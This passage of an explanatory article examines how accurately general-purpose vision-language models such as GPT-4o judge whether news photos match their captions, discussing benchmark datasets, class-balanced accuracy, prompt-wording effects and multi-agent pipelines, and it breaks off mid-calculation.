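# Zero-shot vision-language models as checkers of photos and their text: accuracy, prompting and retrieved reference images

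## What does it mean to check whether a photo and its text agree?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. General-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini can be asked whether a news photo and its caption agree, and they answer without training for that task. This check is useful because a photo can mislead people without being edited. According to a Reuters explainer on ThePrint, some social media users share real photos of past events as if they were current. Researchers call an unaltered photo used this way an out-of-context image. The claim photo is the photo whose accompanying text someone wants to check.

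On July 8, 2026, President Donald Trump posted a photo on Truth Social as evidence of American "retribution" against Iran. Payne (2026), in *Image Trump Posted as 'Retribution' Against Iran Does NOT Show July 2026*, found that the photo shows Israel attacking Iran on June 15, 2025. Trump had taken the photo from another account, which has since acknowledged the mistake.

What was wrong with Trump's post depends on which of three questions one asks. The entity question is whether the photo shows a person, place or event that the text names (an "entity"). Here the country is right but the event is wrong. The pair question is whether the photo shows the occasion that the text describes. It does not, so this is a mismatched pair; a photo with its proper caption is a matched pair. The truth question is whether the text is right about the world, in this case whether the United States bombed Iran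 in July 2026. The photo cannot settle that, because a picture of an older attack is not evidence for or against a newer one.

People do post true texts with unrelated photos. Full Fact's *Viral video of protesters tearing down Maduro billboard is from 2024* confirms that the United States seized the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026. Social media users then shared a picture of an American soldier beside a hooded prisoner, supposedly Maduro. An AFP report on NDTV and Maldita.es' *Es falso que el encapuchado de esta fotografía sea Nicolás Maduro* (2026) both identify the prisoner as Saddam Hussein in 2003. Posts about two oil tankers that caught fire in the Strait of Hormuz on 31 August 2026 also used an unrelated picture, a thumbnail whose exploding ship came from a photo of Istanbul. VERA Files' *Vessel explosion photo is from Istanbul, NOT the Strait of Hormuz* (2026)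 traced it by reverse image search, which takes a photo and returns pages with the same or a similar image. The fact-checkers rated the posts "False" because of the mismatched photo, but they did not dispute the fires.

A false text can also accompany a photo that fits it. In July 2026 the office of Senator Mitch McConnell released a picture of him in a rehabilitation facility with his wife, Elaine Chao. Posts on X claimed that the photo dated from a hospitalization in 2023 or that AI had generated it. McCullough (2026), in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, found no earlier copy online, and the forensics experts whom PolitiFact consulted found no evidence of AI generation. The photo shows both people in the claim, but the claim is false. Asking whether the photo and text agree is awkward here, because the text is about the photo itself.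 In other cases the text is false and the photo doesn't fit it either. In May 2025 Trump held up a picture in the Oval Office that he said showed burials of white South African farmers, but Reuters (2025) identified the image as coming from its own footage of humanitarian workers lifting body bags in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

Checking whether a photo shows the entities named in its caption does not settle whether the photo and caption belong together. Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) observe in *NewsCLIPpings* that genuine news often mentions people or things without picturing them, so a missing entity is weak evidence of a mismatch. A visible entity does not prove a match either, since a photo of Angela Merkel at one summit can sit above a caption about her somewhere else. When the entity is a country, a photo can show only a small part of it, such as a street or a coastline,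 so the practical question is whether the photo was taken there.

Whether a photo is genuine is a separate question from whether it matches its text. Drchal (2026), in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*, makes the truth of an image-text claim depend on the statement, on whether the images are authentic or edited, and on whether their context is right. Ai, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradigm Shift*, a survey of vision-language models for detecting fake news, also separate authenticity from consistency between photo and text, and add the intent to manipulate. Forgery detection looks for traces of editing or of an image generator, but a photo can pass every forensic test and still have a wrong caption.

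### From pixels to an answer

The model converts both the photo and the question into lists of numbers. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model represents each token as a long list of numbers. The software also cuts the photo into a grid of small squares called patches, and a network called the vision encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers. In many models, a further layer converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The resulting image tokens sit next to the text tokens in the language model's input.

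The model's attention layers then let the tokens influence one another, so the patches where a bridge appears can affect the numbers for "bridge" in the question. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, selects one, adds it to the answer and repeats the calculation. Ai and colleagues write the probability of a whole explanation as the product P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × P(r₃ | r₁, r₂) and so on, where each r is a token and every factor also depends on the photo, the claim and any retrieved material.

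A model answers a yes-or-no question in its first token or so. In *Verifying Cross-modal Entity Consistency in News using Vision-language Models*, Tahmasebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) ask, for example, "Is the location of London Bridge shown in the image?" and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

CLIP, an older model that appears often in this literature, scores how similar a photo and a caption are but doesn't write an answer. The score comes from two encoders, one for images and one for text, which were trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web to produce similar lists of numbers for matching images and texts. CLIP is therefore not a "vision-language model" as defined above, although some surveys include it.

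Unless someone supplies more material, the model has only the photo, the prompt and what it retained from training, and it does not search an archive. To reject Trump's Iran photo on that basis, it would have to recognise the picture or find something in it that rules out July 2026.

Zero-shot use means using the model as released, with no fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) and a prompt that contains instructions but no worked examples. Ai and colleagues use a broader term, parameter freezing, for any use that leaves the model's parameters unchanged, including prompts with worked examples. By the zero-shot definition, the baseline system in Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, is not fully zero-shot, because its prompt for generating questions includes human-written questions from the three most similar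 training claims. A prompt can include a reference image (a picture of the entity from the web or a knowledge base) or text from web pages and still be zero-shot, because these additions give the model evidence about the case without showing it how to do the task.

A zero-shot model, which nobody trained to check captions, may still have had the photo and its original caption in its training data. To avoid this, Xiao, Han and colleagues (2025) limited their dataset, *XFACTA*, to posts from January 2024 onwards, because GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. The date limit gives less protection with models whose training data run into 2025 or later, since those data may include text about the same posts.

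### What counts as a good score

Accuracy is the share of pairs that a checker judges correctly. It is the figure that papers quote first, and it can mislead badly when one kind of pair outnumbers the other. Take an invented set of 100 pairs, 90 matched and 10 mismatched, and three ways of judging them:

| Checker | Correct on 90 matched pairs | Correct on 10 mismatched pairs | Overall accuracy |
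|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "match" | 90 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 90% |
| Compares photo and text, right 8 times in 10 | 72 (80%) | 8 (80%) | 80% |
| Tosses a coin (on average) | 45 (50%) | 5 (50%) | 50% |

The constant answer has the best overall accuracy but never catches a miscaptioned photo. The two middle columns show this failure because they give accuracy by class, which is the share judged correctly among matched pairs and, separately, among mismatched pairs (or among true and false claims, where a dataset has those). Overall accuracy is the average of the two class accuracies, weighted by the number of pairs in each class. For the second checker, that is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 80% = 80%.

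The chance level is the accuracy a checker can reach without examining the pair. With two possible answers and equal classes, always giving the same answer yields 50%. With unequal classes, always giving the more common answer yields the share of the larger class, which is 90% in the table. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows the share of each class.

When half the pairs match and half don't, guessing gives 50% accuracy on average, but a checker can still favor one answer. Luo and colleagues found a strong bias in human judges. They gave 200 image-caption pairs, half of them mismatched, to five online workers each and told them not to use search engines. Average accuracy was 65.6%, but it was 96.2% on matched pairs and only 35.0% on mismatched ones, so the workers judged most pairs to be matched. The wording of the task probably contributed, because workers had to say whether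 the image "could" belong to the caption, and a well-chosen wrong photo could. Accuracy was also lower on pairs where workers thought a search would help (58.9%, against 76.0% elsewhere), which suggests that unfamiliar subjects caused many of the errors.

### The datasets behind the figures

Those 200 pairs came from NewsCLIPpings, the standard test of the pair question. Luo and colleagues started with captioned photos from The Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and The Washington Post, and used software to find another real photo that would look plausible with a given caption. The software looked for a photo that CLIP rated as similar to the caption, a photo whose own caption was similar, a photo of the same person in a different context, or a photo of the same type of scene. Each caption occurs once with its own photo and once with a wrong one, so half the pairs are mismatched and the text alone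 doesn't show which. *Multi-MLLM Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Context News Detection* (2025) still calls it the largest benchmark for out-of-context news, and most studies report results on one subset with 7,264 test pairs. Because all the captions come from published news, they are true as far as the newspapers were right, and a checker that judged only the truth of the text would score 50%.

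For the entity question, Tahmasebi and colleagues extended three existing news datasets. In TamperedNews-Ent (English-language news) and News400-Ent (three German news sites), a human annotator with access to the web marked whether each person, location or event from the article is visible in its photo. MMG-Ent has 200 pairs of a photo and a city, country or continent, with false locations swapped in to create negative cases. It has no persons, events or reference images.

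The chance level on these datasets is hard to determine because Tahmasebi and colleagues don't report accuracy by class. Their dataset statistics list 2,940 person entities for TamperedNews-Ent, of which only 104 are visible, but in the text they mention around 100 samples per entity type. They don't say whether the reported accuracies cover all the listed entities or only the visible ones. On persons, a checker that always answered "no" would score 96.5% in the first case, and one that always answered "yes" would score 100% in the second. The event entities in News400-Ent come from only 25 articles.

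XFacta consists of 2,400 posts from X, dated January 2024 to April 2025, half real and half fake. The real posts come from news organisations such as CNN and the BBC. BBC-certified journalists or Community Notes, X's system of user corrections, had flagged the fake ones. A checker has to call each post real or fake, and this single judgement combines whether the photo and text agree, whether the text is true and whether the photo is forged. Xiao and colleagues label fake posts as deepfakes, out-of-context images or misleading text, sometimes with more than one label, but the out-of-context label doesn't indicate whether the text is true. Some of the real posts carry photos from unrelated events, which Xiao and colleagues do not count as misinformation because nobody meant to mislead. A checker that flags such a post is marked wrong, even though it has correctly identified a mismatch. Xiao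 and colleagues report accuracy by class throughout, but they ran many of their comparisons on a development set of 240 posts, where a single post shifts a class figure by 0.8 percentage points.

AVerImaTeC comes closest to what fact-checkers do, and it tests the truth question. Its 1,297 claims, each a text with one or more photos, come from fact-checking articles, and a system must label each claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting/cherry-picking". A claim can be "refuted" because the text is false, because it misuses the photo, or both, so the truth question includes the pair question. Because fact-checkers mostly investigate things that look wrong, 95.3% of the training claims and 78.1% of the test claims are "refuted". A system that always answered "refuted" would therefore get 78.1% of the test verdicts right.

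Cao and colleagues close this loophole by counting a verdict only if the system also retrieves enough of the evidence that human annotators found, with a threshold of 0.3 on the evidence score. Always answering "refuted" without evidence would therefore score zero. The winning system in their 2026 competition scored 0.5455, which is lower than always answering "refuted" would score on verdicts alone, but the task is harder because it also requires evidence.

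## How is the model asked, and how much does the wording matter?

In one test on news photos, the open model LLaVA-1.5's accuracy at judging whether a named person was visible ranged from 29% to 68%, depending only on the wording of the question. Tahmasebi and colleagues ran this test while building their entity check, a good example of zero-shot questioning. The check finds the names in an article, puts each name into a question, and turns the model's output into a yes or a no.

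The system uses two existing programs to list the people, places and events named in the article: spaCy, which analyses text, and Wikifier, which links words to Wikipedia entries. For each name, it fills in a question template and gives the vision-language model only the photo and that question, not the article. If an article names two politicians who are both in the photo but reports that the wrong one resigned, the correct answer to each question is still "yes", so the system misses the error.

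### Forcing a yes or a no

A model that answers freely may hedge or describe the photo instead of answering. Tahmasebi and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities of the possible answers. The model's vocabulary contains several spellings of each answer, such as "Yes", "yes" and "YES", and each spelling has its own probability of coming next. If Y is the total probability of all spellings of "yes", and N that of all spellings of "no", then

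P(yes) = Y / (Y + N)

and the system answers "yes" when P(yes) is above 0.5.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.45 to "Yes", 0.04 to "yes" and 0.01 to "YES", and 0.20 to "No", 0.15 to "no" and 0.05 to "NO". Then Y is 0.50, N is 0.40, and P(yes) is 0.50 / 0.90, or about 0.56. The remaining 0.10, spread over all other tokens, is not used.

Because the formula ignores the other tokens, it can give the same score to a model that is split between "yes" and "no" and a model that would have declined to answer. For example, another model might give "yes" 0.05, "no" 0.04, and the remaining 0.91 to tokens that begin an answer such as "I can't tell". Its P(yes) would also be 0.56.

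The formula above is the natural reading of the method, but the paper's wording allows another. The method applies softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, to the "cumulative sum of the tokens" in each class, but the paper doesn't specify whether the sum is of raw scores or of probabilities. Because softmax takes exponentials, adding the raw scores amounts to multiplying the probabilities of the spellings. In the example, that gives 0.45 × 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.00018 for "yes" and 0.20 × 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0015 for "no". P(yes) falls to about 0.11, so the same output counts as a "no".

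An earlier paper from the same group suggests that the rule uses probabilities. In *Multimodal Misinformation Detection using Large Vision-Language Models*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2024) used the same rule to rank search results by their relevance to a claim. They also tried adding a third class for all other tokens, and they explicitly describe summing probabilities for that class. The two-class rule ranked text better than either this variant or a version that used the whole vocabulary. They suggest that probability on irrelevant tokens adds noise to the ranking. For images, none of these scores beat the older CLIP similarity score.

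### Four wordings of one question

To choose a template, Tahmasebi and colleagues tried four on TamperedNews-Ent, their English-language dataset, with three open models from 2023 and no reference images. Two of the templates ask whether the entity is visible and two ask whether it is consistent with the photo. Each cell gives the accuracy for persons, places and events, in that order:

| Question | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
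|---|---|---|---|
| Is *type name* shown in the image? | 0.39 / 0.47 / 0.48 | 0.73 / 0.72 / 0.59 | 0.52 / 0.52 / 0.76 |
| The same, plus "Answer with yes or no." | 0.33 / 0.37 / 0.63 | 0.65 / 0.64 / 0.83 | 0.68 / 0.64 / 0.70 |
| Is the content of the image consistent with the *type name*? | 0.39 / 0.30 / 0.70 | 0.60 / 0.60 / 0.87 | 0.29 / 0.44 / 0.78 |
| Is any *type* from the image consistent with *name*? | 0.78 / 0.69 / 0.20 | 0.70 / 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.51 / 0.47 / 0.67 |

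No prompt template worked best for every model and category. Adding "Answer with yes or no" raised LLaVA's accuracy on persons by 16 points but lowered InstructBLIP's by 8. BLIP-2's accuracy on events ranged from 0.20 to 0.70 depending on the wording, and the wording that did worst on events did best on persons and places.

In Tahmasebi and colleagues' table, InstructBLIP and LLaVA both score highest with a visibility question on persons and places, and with a consistency question on events. The researchers write, however, that visibility questions work better for persons and events, and consistency questions for places. Anyone reusing the templates should follow the table.

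Without accuracy by class, it is unclear whether the good templates helped the models recognise events or made them say "no" more often. BLIP-2 gave a usable answer to every event question in the last row, so reversing all of its answers would have raised its accuracy from 0.20 to 0.80. Accuracy this far below chance suggests that the wording pushed the model towards one answer. The same bias could also produce high scores. If the accuracies cover all 501 listed event entities, of which 66 are visible, always answering "no" would score 0.87, equal to InstructBLIP's best result on events.

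The template test is a weak guide to the paper's main results for two further reasons. First, it apparently used the models' written replies, because it counts answers in an unknown format (as much as 22% for LLaVA on events), whereas the yes/no formula always returns one of the two answers. Second, the scores change in the later experiments, even though the paper says these use each model's best prompt. On the same dataset, InstructBLIP's accuracy goes from 0.73 to 0.66 for persons, from 0.72 to 0.81 for places and from 0.87 to 0.76 for events. The paper does not explain the change.

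Results vary partly because the templates contain different questions. A photo of a ballot box is consistent with an election in almost any country, but it doesn't show a particular one. In the 2024 ranking experiment, images were ranked most accurately when the model was asked whether the image and the text mention the same person or topic. With this question, 9.65% of top-ranked images were correct, against 7.71% when the model was asked whether the text described the image. Tahmasebi and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, in which most images labelled as evidence merely share a person or topic with the claim. The best prompt was the one closest to what the labels recorded, which may differ from what a fact-checker wants to know.

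### Choosing the best prompt on the test data

A researcher who tries several prompts on a test set and reports the best result will overstate the model's accuracy, even if all the prompts are equally good. Suppose that four templates each have a true accuracy of 70% and that the test has 100 pairs. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, and the best of four independent measurements is on average about one standard error above the true accuracy, or around 75%. The overstatement is usually smaller in practice, because the templates are tested on the same pairs and tend to fail on the same ones, but it grows with the number of prompts.

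Tahmasebi and colleagues compared their templates on TamperedNews-Ent and then reported main results on the same dataset, so those results may be inflated. Their German dataset, News400-Ent, is a fairer test if they carried the templates over unchanged, but they also compared templates on the other datasets.

The remedy is to choose the prompt on separate data, as *Generalizable Detection of AI Generated Images with Large Models* (2026) does, though it studies generated images, not captions. It builds each prompt from one of six system prompts, one of seven questions and one of four output instructions, and keeps the combination with the highest accuracy on a development set for all later experiments.

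Another option is to report accuracy for a typical prompt instead of the best one. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tried 61 prompts on ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that small changes in phrasing could move accuracy by up to 15%. It discarded the top and bottom tenth of the scores and averaged the rest. For GPT-4o on MMStar, a set of multiple-choice questions about single images, this average was 55.5%, compared with 53.5% for the simplest prompt. The questions did not involve captions, so the size of the effect may not transfer, but accuracy measured with only one prompt deserves the same caution in caption checking.

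### Asking for reasons

The yes/no check reads the model's first reaction. With larger models, researchers more often ask for reasoning before the verdict. Xiao and colleagues compared four ways of doing this on XFacta, their dataset of posts from X:

- In chain of thought, the model writes a rationale along with its label.
- In prompt ensembles, the model answers several differently worded prompts and then combines its own answers into one.
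- In self-consistency, the model answers the same prompt several times and the majority wins.
- In multi-step reasoning, the model examines each type of evidence in a separate call, and a last call draws the partial results together.

In every case, the model also received text that a web search had found for the post's wording and for its photo. The experiment therefore measures how well each method uses evidence, and its scores say little about a model that has only the photo and the caption. It used 120 real and 120 fake posts. The table gives overall accuracy in percent, with accuracy on real and fake posts in brackets:

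| Model | Chain of thought | Prompt ensembles | Self-consistency | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.3 (98.3 / 78.3) | 90.0 (100 / 80.0) | 88.3 (97.5 / 79.2) | 91.3 (91.7 / 90.8) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.8 (98.3 / 69.2) | 85.4 (98.3 / 72.5) | 86.7 (98.3 / 75.0) | 81.3 (90.0 / 72.5) |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 54.8 (84.2 / 24.1) | 67.1 (90.0 / 44.0) | 61.0 (64.0 / 58.2) | 62.1 (78.4 / 45.9) |

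Xiao and colleagues conclude that stronger models depend less on the reasoning method. This fits the gap in overall accuracy between the best and worst methods, which is 3.0 points for GPT-4o, 5.4 for Gemini and 12.3 for Qwen. GPT-4o's gap amounts to seven posts, but its results change more when fake and real posts are counted separately. Compared with chain of thought, multi-step reasoning let GPT-4o catch 15 more of the 120 fake posts but made it reject 8 more of the 120 real ones. Some of those rejections were reasonable, because a few of the real posts have photos from unrelated events. This trade-off may suit someone who screens posts for human review better than a platform that labels posts automatically.

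Qwen's results depend even more on the balance between the classes. With chain of thought, it accepted most posts, real or fake, and caught only 24.1% of the fakes. Self-consistency raised that to 58.2% but lowered accuracy on real posts by 20 points. Prompt ensembles gave the best overall accuracy but missed more than half of the fakes.

After this comparison, Xiao and colleagues used multi-step reasoning on the remaining 2,160 posts. GPT-4o scored 88.6% on these, 2.7 points lower than on the 240 posts. Choosing the method with the best score tends to overstate its accuracy, which would produce a drop like this, but the drop could also be due to chance.

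All four methods ask for reasoning, so the comparison can't show whether reasoning beats a direct answer. Recent results on other tasks are mixed. *ActionLens* (2026) compares direct answers with two reasoning prompts on 1,194 questions about actions, interactions and gaze. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 65.9% when it answered directly, 62.9% when it reasoned step by step, and 56.2% when it first made a plan. Reasoning helped with gaze direction but hurt on interactions, where accuracy fell from 76.4% to 39.6% with the planning prompt. Ismithdeen and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better with room to reason and worse when restricted to a single letter, while short, direct prompts worked best for the open models. A forced yes or no may therefore suit InstructBLIP better than GPT-4o.

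Ismithdeen and colleagues also report that the two proprietary models were more sensitive to phrasing than the open ones, which seems to contradict Xiao and colleagues. The choice of prompts probably explains much of the difference. Xiao and colleagues compared four sensible methods, whereas the 61 prompts include misleading and deliberately bad ones. A model that follows instructions well will also follow bad ones. When a prompt told GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to act as a careless student, they lost about half of their accuracy on average.

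### Stable accuracy, unstable answers

Rewording a question can change many of a model's answers even when it leaves accuracy almost unchanged. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), rewording a question about breast density changed 37.6% of InternVL's answers but raised its accuracy by only 1.3 points. Across the tested models and both question types, between 3% and 38% of answers changed, mostly from one wrong option to another.

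When a caption check has only two possible answers, every changed verdict turns a correct answer into an error or an error into a correct answer. Rewording the prompt can therefore change verdicts without changing accuracy, but only if the two kinds of change are equally common. A researcher comparing averages would then see no problem, but a journalist who rephrased the question about one photo could get the opposite verdict. Answers can also vary between runs of the same prompt. Kheddache and Lalonde (2025), in *Effectiveness of Large Multimodal Models in Detecting Disinformation*, ran GPT-4o repeatedly on disinformation datasets and proposed this variability as a measure of reliability alongside accuracy.

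In the tests in *PARC* (2025), wordy rephrasings and antonyms hurt models' performance most, while turning a question into an instruction did less harm. "Does the caption match the photo?" and "Is the photo out of context?" have opposite correct answers, so a developer who switches between them should test the checker again.

### Nudging the model towards one label

A prompt can also tell the model which label to prefer when it is unsure. In *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?*, Skoularikis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.2-11B to sort 9,576 AI-generated images and their texts into misinformation, satire and art, with equal numbers of each. Accuracy with the plain prompt was 50.09%. The model often confused satire with misinformation, so they added a sentence telling it to choose "misinformation" when unsure between the two, and accuracy rose to 62.28%. It rose to 66.65% when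 they kept that sentence and had the model describe the image in a separate step before classifying it.

The nudge changed how the model resolved doubtful cases without giving it new information about any image, and the gain depends on how common each label is. For example, a hypothetical caption checker might get 90% of matched pairs and 60% of mismatched pairs right, and a nudge towards "mismatch" might change both figures to 80%. Accuracy would then rise from 75% to 80% on a test set with equal classes, but fall from 87% to 80% on a stream of posts in which 90% of the pairs match. Skoularikis and colleagues report only overall accuracy for these prompts, so the number of satirical posts that the nudge caused the model to mislabel as "misinformation" is unknown.

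With yes/no scoring, a developer can make the same adjustment more precisely by moving the threshold. For example, requiring P(yes) to exceed 0.7 makes the checker less likely to accept a match. The developer can measure the effect on each class with development data before using the new threshold.

### Splitting the question among several agents

Some systems divide the task among several calls to a model, known as agents, each with its own instructions. In *E-FreeM2*, Phan, Pham and colleagues (2025) had Gemini compare the caption with retrieved evidence, then had GPT-4o mini reach a verdict from that comparison and the photo. The system scored 90.0% on NewsCLIPpings. They didn't test the prompts separately from the evidence, so it is unclear how much the two-stage design contributed to this result.

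AgentM3D, the system presented in *Agentic Mixed-Source Multi-Modal Misinformation Detection with Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), sorts posts into four groups: real, false text, false image, and mismatch between text and image. One agent first checks whether the text is true, then a second checks the image, and a third checks whether the two belong together. The process stops at the first problem.

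For difficult posts, each agent produces up to five candidate answers and a separate reward model scores them, a technique called best-of-N. For the text and image checks, a critic agent adds a second score, using tools that look for logical errors or signs of forgery. A planning agent decides which posts need this extra work, and it chose 69.1% of the posts in one test set and 77.2% in the other.

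The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba. MMD-Agent is an earlier system that also checks the text, then the image, then whether the two match. The MMFakeBench results are for a sample of 1,000 posts, and the combined set has 900 posts from three other datasets.

| Method | MMFakeBench | Combined set |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 46.9 | 33.6 |
| One prompt, best of five | 45.7 | 33.6 |
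| MMD-Agent | 59.4 | 43.3 |
| MMD-Agent, best of five | 60.1 | 42.3 |
| AgentM3D | 62.0 | 48.1 |

The single prompt does very poorly on the combined set. It scores about the same as always answering "real", which would get 33.3% because a third of those posts are real. Generating five answers and picking the best doesn't help. Moving from one prompt to MMD-Agent gives the largest gain, 12.5 points on MMFakeBench and 9.7 on the combined set. AgentM3D adds another 2.6 and 4.8 points. The smaller Qwen3-VL-4B shows the same pattern. On MMFakeBench it scores 42.9% with one prompt, 55.2% with MMD-Agent and 58.1% with AgentM3D.

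These gains could come partly from the extra information the agents receive, as well as from splitting the question. AgentM3D gives its text agent retrieved evidence and gives its image and matching agents a description of the photo from an analysis tool, while the single prompt contains only the post. Adding a critic to the matching step slightly lowered accuracy.

Running the checks in sequence also lets errors accumulate. A real post must pass all three, so if each agent wrongly rejects 10% of real posts independently of the others, only about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) get through. A true text with the wrong photo reaches the matching agent only if both earlier agents pass it. If the text agent wrongly calls the text false, the system flags the post for the wrong reason and never compares the photo with the caption.

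## How accurate are the models when they see only the photo and the text?

Given only the photo and the text, GPT-4o correctly judged 83% of the NewsCLIPpings pairs and 71% of a sample of XFacta posts. It accepted too many wrong photos on NewsCLIPpings but rejected about half of the genuine posts on XFacta. Smaller open models, which answered questions about one named entity at a time, scored from 11% to 81%. Some of these scores may be lower than a checker could get without looking at the photo.

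### Persons, places and events

Tahmasebi and colleagues tested four open models from 2023 and 2024, none with more than 13 billion parameters. The table shows their accuracy without reference images.

| Dataset and entity type | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 | Mantis | DeepSeek-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TamperedNews-Ent, persons | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| TamperedNews-Ent, places | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
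| TamperedNews-Ent, events | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| News400-Ent, persons | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| News400-Ent, places | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| News400-Ent, events | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| MMG-Ent, cities | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| MMG-Ent, countries | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| MMG-Ent, continents | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.76 |

On the English articles, the models generally did best on places, then events, then persons. The researchers describe this as the general order, but on the German articles three of the four models did worse on events than on persons.

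Mantis's scores on MMG-Ent fall from 0.60 for cities to 0.26 for countries and 0.11 for continents. This is odd, because a photo of Paris is also a photo of France and of Europe, so a model that recognises the city should also get the country and continent right. Ignorance doesn't explain the low scores, because a model that guessed at random would score about 0.50 whatever the mix of true and false locations, and would hardly ever score as low as 0.11 on a set of this size.

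Mantis's score of 0.11 on continents is a poor measure of whether it recognises places. If a model ignores the photo, its accuracies on true and on false locations add up to 1. If the test had equal numbers of true and false locations, 0.11 is the average of Mantis's two accuracies, so they add up to only 0.22. Mantis would then have said "yes" far more often to the wrong continent than to the right one, and a fault in the question or the scoring would be a more likely cause than an inability to recognise places. If the numbers were unequal, a simpler explanation is that Mantis nearly always gave the rarer answer. Reversing all of its answers would give 0.74 on countries and 0.89 on continents, which beats DeepSeek-VL, the best of the four models.

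### What a constant answer would score

Most names in a news article belong to people and places that its photo doesn't show. If Tahmasebi and colleagues scored every entity in their dataset statistics, a checker that always answered "no" would do very well:

| Dataset and entity type | Entities listed | Visible in the photo | Always "no" | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TamperedNews-Ent, persons | 2,940 | 104 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
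| TamperedNews-Ent, places | 2,419 | 123 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| TamperedNews-Ent, events | 501 | 66 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| News400-Ent, persons | 3,498 | 642 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| News400-Ent, places | 3,276 | 926 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| News400-Ent, events | 489 | 137 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Always giving the same answer is more accurate than the best model in four of the six rows. But the researchers may have scored only the visible entities. If so, the right answer was always "yes", and an accuracy of 0.66 would mean the model missed about a third of the visible people.

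Tahmasebi and colleagues may also have mixed visible entities with false ones. The original data, TIB's *TamperedNews Dataset*, contains "tampered" entities, which replace the names in the article. If there were equal numbers of visible and tampered entities, guessing would score 0.50, and 0.66 would be only modestly better. Because they don't state which pairs they scored, these accuracies can't be used as recognition rates.

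Another test in the same study has a clearer chance level. The researchers compared each article's original entities with a tampered set, and counted the article as correct if the highest probability of "yes" went to an original entity. Guessing would score about 0.50 if the two sets are the same size. On TamperedNews-Ent, InstructBLIP scored 0.86 on persons when the substitutes were random and 0.79 when they had the same nationality and gender. On places, it scored 0.91 with random substitutes and 0.87 with substitutes 25 to 200 kilometres away. The researchers don't say whether the models had reference images in this test, so the scores may not reflect the photo and text alone. The scores still suggest that the probabilities contain information about the photo. However, choosing between two sets is easier than answering yes or no about a single name, and a threshold of 0.5 may work poorly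 for some models.

### The same model leans both ways

NewsCLIPpings gives firmer figures for whole pairs, because exactly half of them match. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *CMIE*, gave GPT-4o the 7,264 test pairs and asked for a label and an explanation. It judged 83% correctly, including 89% of the matched pairs and 76% of the mismatched ones. Xiao and colleagues ran GPT-4o without evidence on samples from four datasets, with these accuracies in percent:

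| Dataset | Overall | True or matched | False or mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snopes+Reuters | 91.9 | 93.5 | 90.3 |
| NewsCLIPpings | 80.7 | 88.2 | 73.2 |
| VERITE | 80.1 | 78 | 82 |
| XFacta | 70.5 | 51 | 90 |

The two groups' results on NewsCLIPpings are close, and in both the models tend to answer "match". On XFacta, GPT-4o tended to call posts fake instead. In Xiao and colleagues' main experiment, with 240 posts, it was right on 70.8% of posts overall. It caught 90.8% of the fake posts, including 93.8% of those with out-of-context images, but was right on only 50.8% of the real posts, calling the rest fake.

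The two papers both call GPT-4o "conservative" but mean opposite things. Li and colleagues mean that it accepts a pair when it finds no clear error, while Xiao and colleagues mean that it rejects a post when it finds no support. Li and colleagues also write that GPT-4o's accuracy is lower on real samples than on fake ones, but the figures they base this on, 0.79 and 0.87, are precision. Of the pairs that GPT-4o called matched, 79% were matched, and of those it called mismatched, 87% were mismatched. GPT-4o was more accurate on matched pairs than on mismatched ones.

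The reversal probably comes partly from how the pairs were made. The software behind NewsCLIPpings picks wrong photos that look plausible with the caption, so a mismatched pair often contains no visible contradiction. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o then tends to accept any slight connection between photo and text. For XFacta, Xiao and colleagues took equal numbers of posts from each topic and used an algorithm to select real photos whose visual features were most like those of the fakes. Much of the fake material is about politics and conflict, so the real posts look like the kind of thing people fake.

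The task is also different in XFacta, where a post can be fake because of its text, a forged photo or a mismatch between the two, so the model has more reasons to call it fake. GPT-4o's training data ended before the first XFacta post, so it often couldn't confirm that the event had happened.

Yet the posts alone don't determine which way a model leans. On the same 240 posts, Gemini 2.0 Flash classified 78.3% of the real posts and 65.0% of the fake ones correctly, and Qwen-VL-7B classified 76.7% and 44.4% correctly. According to Xiao and colleagues, these two models tend to call a post real unless the photo and caption clearly conflict. Each model seems to have its own default answer when the evidence is unclear. Neither group tested one model with both questions on both datasets, which would have helped separate the effects of the question, the posts and the model.

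A calculation from signal detection theory shows how much the lean matters. Suppose that GPT-4o gives each post a suspicion score and calls it fake above some threshold. If the scores of real and fake posts form two bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves in standard deviations is

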